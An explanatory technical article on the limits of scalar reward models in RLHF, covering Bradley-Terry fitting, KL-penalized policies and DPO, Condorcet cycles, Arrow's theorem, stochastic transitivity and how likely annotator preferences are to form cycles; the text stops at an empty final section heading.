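# Limits of scalar reward models in learning from human feedback: cyclic preferences, group aggregation and policy collapse

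## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer with a single number. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

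The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 such choices in less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to produce InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons.

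A reward model greatly simplifies people's preferences by giving each answer a single number. This assumes that their choices fit on one scale, which may not be true of a group's choices.

### Where learned rewards are still in use

By 2026, training uses both preference scores and rewards that a program can compute. For a math problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs tests. This is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible and keeping learned rewards for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the two kinds of reward as complements, because a program that checks whether an answer is correct doesn't measure tone,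 style or safety.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this division in *Where and What to Reward?* by training one small base model several times, on 5,000 prompts each time, and varying only the prompts and the reward. Math prompts with a checking program raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 4.3 to 29.9 percent. Chat prompts with a learned reward model raised it to 61.2 percent. On a standard math test, the two runs scored 79.8 and 79.2 respectively. A language model judged the open-ended answers, so some of the gap may come from preferences that the judge and the reward model share. On a second benchmark, after a correction for length and formatting, the gap was still 14 points.

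Developers' reports describe the same split. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both combine checked rewards with a reward model trained on preference data. Both reward models are "generative", meaning they are language models that can write out a comparison of two responses before judging them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that such models generalize better than traditional reward models. Nemotron-Cascade 2 still converts the comparisons into a reward for each response. Rubric rewards, a newer approach described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), also give each response a single number. A language model grades the response on a list of criteria, and the grades are added up or otherwise combined. Developers also still use human choices. Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable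 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### Collecting the choices

The process starts with a language model trained to imitate good answers written by people. The model produces several responses to each prompt, and an annotator compares them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline. The other begins, "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." The annotator picks the first, which adds a row to the dataset containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

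Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. To save time, they had the contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when they were all shuffled into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in training prevented the overfitting.

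Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, contrasts scoring responses with comparing them. An annotator might give a sentence about Paris four out of five, but another annotator's four may mean something else, whereas "B is better than A" needs no common scale. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. They also used simulated feedback to test whether comparisons made better training data. Comparisons did much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently ahead on the Atari games. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on how reliably people can make them than on any general advantage for the learning algorithm.

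Comparing is also easier than writing. A person who could not write a good poem can often tell which of two is better, and Lambert points out that preferences are used where no right answer exists. Anthropic's early annotators rated how much better a response was on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that most developers reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

### From choices to scores

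Write r(y) for the score of a response y to some fixed prompt. Write P(y ≻ y′) for the *preference probability*, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring response has a 73 percent chance of winning with a lead of 1, 88 percent with a lead of 2, and 95 percent with a lead of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

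One justification for the formula comes from the economics of choice. Suppose that an annotator perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. Zeng and colleagues explain that if the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. This account assumes that all annotators share the same scale and disagree only because of random errors. But a preference probability of 0.7 can equally come from a population in which 70 percent of people firmly prefer y and 30 percent firmly prefer y′. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the probability over a population of annotators. The formula itself does not distinguish firm disagreement between people from random error.

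Fitting the scores means choosing r so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each row, in which an annotator chose y over y′, the training program computes a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The gradient on the score difference is equal in size to the probability the model gave the opposite choice, so comparisons that the model predicts confidently and correctly hardly change it. The loss has no term for who made the choice, so all annotators' choices affect the same scores.

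The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which produced probabilities for the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In a model the size of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B, the new layer reduces 4,096 internal values to one. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter language model, partly because training a reward model as large as the language model could be unstable.

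Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged zero.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict people's choices by splitting their annotators into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by annotators they had learned from and 69.6 percent of those made by the left-out group. Two annotators judging the same pair agreed 72.6 percent of the time, so the models predicted an annotator's choices roughly as well as another annotator's choices did.

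### From scores to a policy

The last stage trains the *policy*, the language model's probability distribution over responses. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Maximizing the score alone is risky, because the reward model is only reliable for responses similar to those it learned from. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game of Pong when they fitted the reward to early comparisons and never updated it. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same volley endlessly. RLHF therefore usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. For a given prompt, the training objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

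average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The KL weight β sets the price of moving. (Notation varies: Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy

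π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Some algebra turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the best policy. It keeps the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score; the smaller β is, the more the scores dominate. Actual training only approximates this target, since a neural network cannot adjust the probability of every possible response separately. Some developers and researchers also drop the penalty: Yin and colleagues set β to zero throughout their experiments, and the formula does not cover that case.

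Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the solution can be rearranged to express the score in terms of the optimal policy. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The constant Z is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy being trained and the starting policy: −log σ(β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))), where y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on this loss, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The policy still defines a score implicitly, and the method still relies on the Bradley-Terry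 assumption.

### Ten annotators and three responses

A small invented example casts doubt on that assumption. Ten annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt as follows.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Each annotator in the example ranks the responses without wavering or making mistakes. The ranking is a *total order*, which means that any two responses can be compared and the comparisons never contradict one another. Each annotator's preferences are therefore *transitive*, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences without this property are *intransitive*.

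If every annotator compares every pair, the dataset has thirty rows, ten for each pair, and counting them gives the preference probabilities. A beats B for eight of the ten annotators (the first four and the middle four), B beats C for six (the first four and the last two), and C beats A for six (the middle four and the last two).

| Pair | Annotators in favor | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|
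| A over B | 4 + 4 = 8 | P(A ≻ B) = 0.8 |
| B over C | 4 + 2 = 6 | P(B ≻ C) = 0.6 |
| C over A | 4 + 2 = 6 | P(C ≻ A) = 0.6 |

The reverse probabilities make up the rest: P(B ≻ A) is 0.2, and P(C ≻ B) and P(A ≻ C) are both 0.4.

In the table, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This loop is called a *Condorcet cycle*. The group has no *Condorcet winner*, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, because every response loses to one of the others. The reward model has to give each response a single score, but no three scores can match these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

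## What a single score assumes about preferences

Fitting one score per response with the Bradley-Terry model involves two assumptions. The *ordinal* assumption is that the responses can be ranked so that the majority prefers the higher-ranked of any two. The *additive* assumption is about the size of each majority. If a fraction P of annotators prefers A to B, the log-odds of that preference are log(P/(1 − P)). Bradley-Terry sets these log-odds equal to A's score minus B's score, so the log-odds for A over C must equal those for A over B plus those for B over C.

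The ten annotators' cycle violates both assumptions. Other groups violate only the additive one, and a reward model can still rank their responses wrongly.

### Representing preferences by numbers

Suppose a person can compare any two items in a finite set, a condition called *completeness*, and the comparisons are transitive. Economists showed long ago that a utility function then exists that gives the higher number to whichever of two items the person prefers. One way to build it is to count how many other items each item beats. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 100, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 3, 2 and 1.

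In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a stronger result about preferences between lotteries, such as a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. They added two conditions to completeness and transitivity. *Continuity* means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. *Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers. Anyone who meets all four conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. This function represents the size of the gaps between options as well as their order. For example, B's utility is halfway between those of A and C if the person is indifferent between B and a coin flip between A and C.

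RLHF needs the size of the differences between scores to be meaningful, because a policy assigns probabilities to responses and training maximizes the average score. Lambert describes the 1947 von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem as RLHF's justification for a scalar reward, and argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold. People's preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex.

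Pooling the ten annotators' labels by majority produces preferences that are complete but not transitive. Continuity and independence cannot be checked, because annotators compare single responses, not lotteries over responses. Bradley-Terry instead infers the gaps between scores from the share of annotators who choose each response, so a gap is large when nearly everyone agrees, even if nobody cares much about the difference.

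### Scores exist exactly when there is no cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles are the only obstacle to the ordinal assumption for a finite set of responses without ties. They define a score as *capturing* the group's preferences if r(y) is greater than r(y′) whenever P(y ≻ y′) is greater than one half, and show that such a score exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The definition ignores the size of the majority, so it covers every way of turning scores into probabilities in which the higher score wins more often.

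One direction of the proof extends the earlier argument about A, B and C to cycles of any length. The score would have to fall at every step around the cycle, but the last step leads back to the starting response.

For the other direction, suppose that there is no cycle. A ranking can then be built from the top:

1. Start at any response. If another response beats it, move to that one, and keep going.
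2. This walk never returns to a response it has already visited, because that would complete a cycle. The number of responses is finite, so the walk must stop.
3. It stops at a response that no other response beats. Since there are no ties, this response beats all the others. Give it the highest score and set it aside.
4. The remaining responses contain no cycle either, so repeat the walk among them to find the next-highest score.

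At the end, every response beats all those with lower scores, as the definition requires. Liu and colleagues' proof builds the same ranking by inserting responses into a chain one at a time.

If preferences among responses contain a cycle, they also contain a cycle of three. In a cycle of four, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D also beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D instead, then A, B and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. Checking the 84 possible triples is therefore enough to rule out cycles among nine responses.

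This shortcut can fail when responses tie. If B and D tie, and A and C also tie, the loop of four contains no cycle of three. Even with ties, scores that fit the preferences exist exactly when the preferences contain no cycles, provided that tied responses can have different scores.

Under the random rankings that Liu and colleagues study, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, but the theorem applies to any group.

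### Log-odds around a loop

The additive assumption has a similarly simple test. If log-odds are differences of scores, then going around the loop from A to B to C and back gives

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for any scores and for a loop of any length. For the ten annotators, the sum is

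ln(0.8/0.2) + ln(0.6/0.4) + ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 4 + 2 ln 1.5 ≈ 2.20

The same condition can be stated in odds, which multiply where log-odds add. The odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C, so Bradley-Terry implies odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or a preference probability of 0.86. The actual probability is 0.4. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares the condition to a currency market. If changing dollars into euros, then yen, then back into dollars never yields a profit or loss, a single price for each currency determines all the exchange rates. The ten annotators' odds for A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, whereas Bradley-Terry requires 1.

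When the probabilities of all pairs are known, log-odds that sum to zero around every loop of three responses are also enough to guarantee that scores exist. One valid choice sets r(C) to zero and every other response's score to its log-odds against C. For any two responses y and y′, the log-odds around the loop through C sum to zero, so the log-odds of y over y′ equal r(y) − r(y′).

A nonzero sum limits how well any reward model can fit the annotators' preferences. Predicting 50 percent every time gives an average loss of 0.693 per comparison, and a model that predicted the ten annotators' preference probabilities exactly would have a loss of 0.615. The best possible scores for A, B and C reduce the loss only to 0.675, less than a quarter of the possible improvement, and more data from the same annotators would not reduce it further.

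*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives a general lower bound on this misfit. The bound grows with the average squared loop sum and applies to scores whose predictions are no more lopsided than the real preferences. The paper also finds that richer features have a drawback. A reward model computes its score from features of the text, and crude features can make two different responses look identical. Richer features separate them, which improves the fit, but also expose more loops that no score can match. In experiments on people's ratings of jokes and sushi and on comparisons of chatbot answers, the total misfit was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

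### A transitive group that Bradley-Terry cannot fit

A group without any cycle can violate the additive assumption just as badly. Suppose ten other annotators rank responses D, E and F to another prompt from best to worst. Five rank them D, E, F, one ranks them D, F, E, and four rank them E, F, D. D is the Condorcet winner, because six annotators prefer it to E and six prefer it to F. Nine prefer E to F. The majorities follow the ranking D, E, F, so by Liu and colleagues' theorem some score captures them.

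However, the loop sum is ln 1.5 + ln 9 − ln 1.5 = ln 9, or 2.20, the same as for the cyclic group. Fitting Bradley-Terry to all thirty comparisons gives the following probabilities.

| Pair | Actual preference probability | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| D over E | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| E over F | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| D over F | 0.6 | 0.74 |

The fitted scores are about 1.17 for E, 1.03 for D and 0 for F. The reward model ranks E above D even though a majority prefers D and scores could have put D first. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the fit ranks responses by total wins. E wins 13 of its 20 comparisons and D wins 12, because E's large win over F outweighs its narrow loss to D.

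*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) demonstrates this failure in game ratings. Elo uses the same logistic formula as Bradley-Terry. The paper examines three-player games in which player 1 has the same probability of beating each opponent, and player 2 beats player 3 with a different probability. Over a substantial range of these probabilities, Elo rates player 2 above player 1, even though player 1 is favored to beat player 2. This happens when player 1 is only slightly more likely than not to win each game and player 2 nearly always beats player 3.

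### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Statisticians have names for the conditions between a bare ranking and a full set of scores. Suppose P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are both at least one half.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(A ≻ C) to be at least one half. Without ties, this is the ordinal assumption.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires P(A ≻ C) to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities.
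- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires P(A ≻ C) to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

Each condition implies the ones above it. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) places the Bradley-Terry model in the strong class. The preferences of the group that ranked D, E and F satisfy the moderate condition but not the strong one, which would require at least nine of the ten to prefer D to F.

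Strong stochastic transitivity also means that a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every third response. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that ranking items by their average chance of winning then recovers the underlying order. With equally many comparisons of every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers it too, even where its probabilities are wrong. For example, if P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) and P(A ≻ C) were all 0.6, Bradley-Terry could not match all three, because under that model the first two imply 0.69 for the third. But it would still rank A first and C last.

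Replacing the logistic function with a different curve could repair that example, but not every case. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives a counterexample with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter and are also in descending order of comfort. Buyers always choose a car that is at least 10 kilometers per liter more efficient, and otherwise they usually choose the more comfortable one. They choose car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 with probability 1.

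Under any model based on score differences, the first two numbers imply that r(1) − r(2) is greater than r(3) − r(4). Rearranging shows that r(1) − r(3) is greater than r(2) − r(4), so buyers should prefer car 1 to car 3 at least as strongly as car 2 to car 4. They do not, because they judge the cars on two qualities, and which one decides depends on the pair. Annotators who weigh accuracy against tone could easily do the same. Shah and colleagues prove that for any set of four or more items, some strongly transitive preferences differ from every score-difference model by at least a fixed average amount, whatever curve the model uses. They also cite experiments on human choices in which such models fit poorly but strong stochastic transitivity usually held.

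Shah and colleagues show that, even without the additive assumption, strong stochastic transitivity is enough in principle to estimate all the pair probabilities nearly as accurately as under Bradley-Terry. However, they suspect that no fast algorithm computes the best estimate. Under the weak or moderate condition, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption at all, so a ranking by itself does little to determine the size of each majority.

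### What the scores leave out

Bradley-Terry has fewer free scores than there are pairs of responses, and the loop conditions account for the difference. A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities but only n − 1 free scores, since adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Three responses have three probabilities and two free scores, and the loop condition fixes the one remaining quantity, the loop sum. Nine responses, the most that Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked at once, have 36 probabilities and 8 free scores, so Bradley-Terry imposes 28 independent conditions.

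These conditions also make prediction possible. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that if every pair has its own probability and nothing links them, comparisons of some pairs reveal nothing about the others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows how much this matters for language models by contrasting reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. The Arena had about 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or around 200 for each of the 8,385 pairs. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. Data that sparse contain no loops, so they cannot directly contradict the additive assumption, which comes into play when the model scores responses that nobody has compared.

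Some models fall between one score per item and one probability per pair. Bertrand and colleagues give each item two numbers, u and v, and set the log-odds of i beating j to u(i)v(j) − v(i)u(j). If every v is 1, this reduces to ordinary score differences, but other values can produce cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) describes the limit of score differences in terms of matrix rank, the number of independent columns in a table. Score differences give the table of log-odds rank two, and more general models allow a higher rank.

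Jiang and colleagues' method, the *Hodge decomposition*, measures what a set of scores leaves out by splitting the log-odds into a part that comes from scores and a cyclic part. With three responses and equally many comparisons of each pair, the cyclic part for each pair is one third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop. Subtracting it from each pair's log-odds leaves values that sum to zero around the loop, so they are score differences.

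| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.654 | 0.732 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| C over A | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |

The score part corresponds to scores of 0.327 for A, 0 for C and −0.327 for B, whose differences are the least-squares fit to the log-odds. These scores match the majority preference only in ranking A over B. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole, and the cyclic part accounts for 72 percent of that total.

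Jiang and colleagues treat the size of this remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. For responses D, E and F, the cyclic part is also 0.732 on every pair, but it makes up only 31 percent of the total because the preference for E over F is so strong. A large remainder therefore indicates a departure from additivity, with or without a majority cycle.

With more responses, the location of the loops also matters. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose combined preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Scores can then separate the groups reliably even though the order within each is meaningless. If some pairs have no comparisons, every loop of three in the data can sum to zero while a longer loop does not. Checking only triples would miss the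 longer loop. The decomposition puts such loops in a separate, *harmonic* part.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses as the true reward would, because its purpose is to identify good responses. It does not need to predict preference probabilities accurately. They call this property *order consistency*, and any increasing transformation of the true reward has it. On this basis, they propose a simpler training method in which an ordinary classifier learns to predict, from a prompt and a single response, whether that response won its comparison. The classifier's output serves as the score.

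The argument holds for best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates several responses and returns the one with the highest score. Replacing scores of 2, 1 and 0 with 2, 1.9 and 0 does not change which response wins. The argument does not hold for the KL-penalized training described earlier, in which the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, while scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 produce 49, 44 and 7 percent. DPO has the same sensitivity because it turns the estimated log-odds directly into ratios of probabilities. For the policy to depend only on which response scores highest, β must approach zero.

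The learned order has to be correct even for best-of-n sampling. Sun and colleagues assume that every response has a true reward and that annotators are more likely to choose the better response when the gap in true reward is larger. This is a score-difference model with an unspecified curve, and it implies strong stochastic transitivity. The preferences of the group that ranked D, E and F violate that condition, and best-of-three sampling with the fitted scores would return E instead of the Condorcet winner D. There is no correct order to recover for A, B and C. The fitted scores put A first, although six of the ten annotators prefer C to A.

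## How consistent people can form an inconsistent group

Each of the ten annotators ranks A, B and C consistently, but their majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It arises because different people make up the majority on each pair.

| Annotators | Ranking | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
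| 4 | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Total "yes" | | 8 | 6 | 6 |

Every annotator answers yes to only two of the three questions, but each question gets a yes from the majority. No consistent person could answer yes to all three.

Some transitivity does carry over from the individuals to the group. Of the ten annotators, eight prefer A to B and six prefer B to C, so at least four must hold both preferences and therefore prefer A to C. But four is not a majority, and the other six can prefer C to A. In general, P(A ≻ C) must be at least P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − 1. Here that lower bound is 0.4, which equals the actual value.

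The same counting limits the strength of a cycle. No ranking can agree with more than two of its three steps, so the three preference probabilities can add up to at most 2. They therefore cannot all exceed two thirds, and they all equal two thirds when a third of the group holds each of the rankings in the table. If more than two thirds of a group agree on every pair, the group cannot have a cycle.

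### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting on pairs is only one way to combine rankings. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their now-standard form. They apply to any rule that combines two or more people's rankings of at least three options into a group ranking.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
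- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person's strict preferences always determine the group's.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how people rank x against y.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Majority voting on pairs fails the social ordering condition.

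A reward model's scores always form a ranking, so the model must violate one of the other conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) identifies independence as the condition that a Bradley-Terry fit violates, since the fitted order of two responses depends on the other comparisons in the dataset. For example, when the ten annotators compare every pair, the fit ranks responses by total wins, which gives A 12, C 10 and B 8. Suppose the four annotators who rank C, A, B change their ranking to C, B, A. Nobody has changed their mind about A and C, and six annotators still prefer C. But the totals are now 12 for B, 10 for C and 8 for A. The reward model now ranks C above A instead of below it, only because four annotators moved B above A. In RLHF, the ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the language model happened to generate for the annotators.

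Some reward models also violate weak Pareto. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. In their example, everyone prefers one of two nearly identical responses, but the best-fitting reward ranks the other one higher. The same weights apply to every response, and fitting them to the comparisons of the other responses reverses the ranking of these two. This cannot happen when each response has its own separately fitted score and annotators compare every pair, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has more total wins.

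Arrow's unrestricted domain condition requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, so a rule can fail because of a single combination. The theorem therefore does not imply that every group's preferences conflict. If a group's majority preferences contain no cycle, scores can still represent them.

The theorem also assumes that a rule can use only rankings. Arrow thought it meaningless to compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rule can escape the impossibility if people give grades, and that Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to utilities that are comparable between people. Pairwise choices provide neither grades nor comparable utilities, so an annotator who slightly prefers C to A and one who finds A offensive add identical rows to the dataset. Developers who reduce graded ratings to "chosen"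 and "rejected" discard information that might have helped.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) also describes how elections differ from RLHF. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates and often rank them all. Annotators compare a few samples from an unlimited space of responses, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig argue that some conditions from voting theory therefore need reformulating and others may not apply. They also reject the conclusion that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input untenable, because which conditions are desirable depends on the decision. However, a larger space of responses does not remove the impossibility, since a reward model that ranks every response also ranks any three of them.

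### How likely is a cycle?

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and the share of annotators who hold each ranking determines whether the group's preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues sampled these shares at random, treating every mix as equally likely, and found that about 6 percent of mixes produced a cycle. That figure is a share of the possible mixes and doesn't estimate how often cycles occur among real people.

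More responses create more opportunities. A hundred responses contain 161,700 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough to make a perfect score impossible. Liu and colleagues first study this under *impartial culture*, the assumption that each annotator independently draws a ranking from all possible rankings with equal probability. They prove that with at least three annotators and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least

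1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12, or one in 18, produce a cycle. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three and ranked at random, the groups are independent, so the chance that none has a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of at least one cycle is therefore above 43 percent with 30 responses and above 94 percent with 150. Counting cycles that span groups would only raise these figures.

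Random rankings treat all responses as equally good, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the *Luce model*, which allows some to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one with probability equal to its share of the remaining weight. If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, the chance that A comes first is 3/6 and the chance that B then comes second is 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/3. Equal weights reproduce impartial culture. If the largest weight is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest, the probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially, but the constants now depend on that multiple and on the number of annotators.

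Condorcet winners also become rare, but much more slowly. For m annotators, Liu and colleagues show that the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This rate is 1/√n for three annotators and 1/n for any even number. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (2022) had established the rate for odd numbers of annotators with random rankings, and Liu and colleagues extended it, up to logarithmic factors, to the Luce model.

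An intuitive argument explains the rate for three annotators. A response is a Condorcet winner if no other response ranks above it on two of the three lists. If a response is about a fraction x of the way down every list, about x²n others rank above it on any two given lists. For there to be none, x must be about 1/√n or smaller. The chance that a given response ranks that high on all three lists is about (1/√n)³. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the chance that there is one is about n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n.

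Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately, but the model behind the theorem supports a narrower conclusion. Under the Luce model, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight, so these scores fit the population's preferences perfectly. Under impartial culture, every pair is tied in the population and all the scores are equal.

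The cycles come from drawing a small panel of annotators from that population. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of the population prefers it, but the majority of a three-person panel prefers the other response 26 percent of the time. For a panel of 101, the figure is below 0.1 percent. With a small panel and many responses, some of these sampling errors are almost certain to form a cycle. A reward model that smooths out these errors may misrepresent the panel but represent the population better. In the theorem, the number of responses grows, not the number of annotators, as Dong and colleagues describe it.

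The limit on the weights also matters. If the best response is never more than, say, ten times as likely to be chosen as the worst, then a very large set must contain many responses of almost equal quality. But real sets can include nonsense that nearly everyone rejects.

### Why real opinion may have fewer cycles

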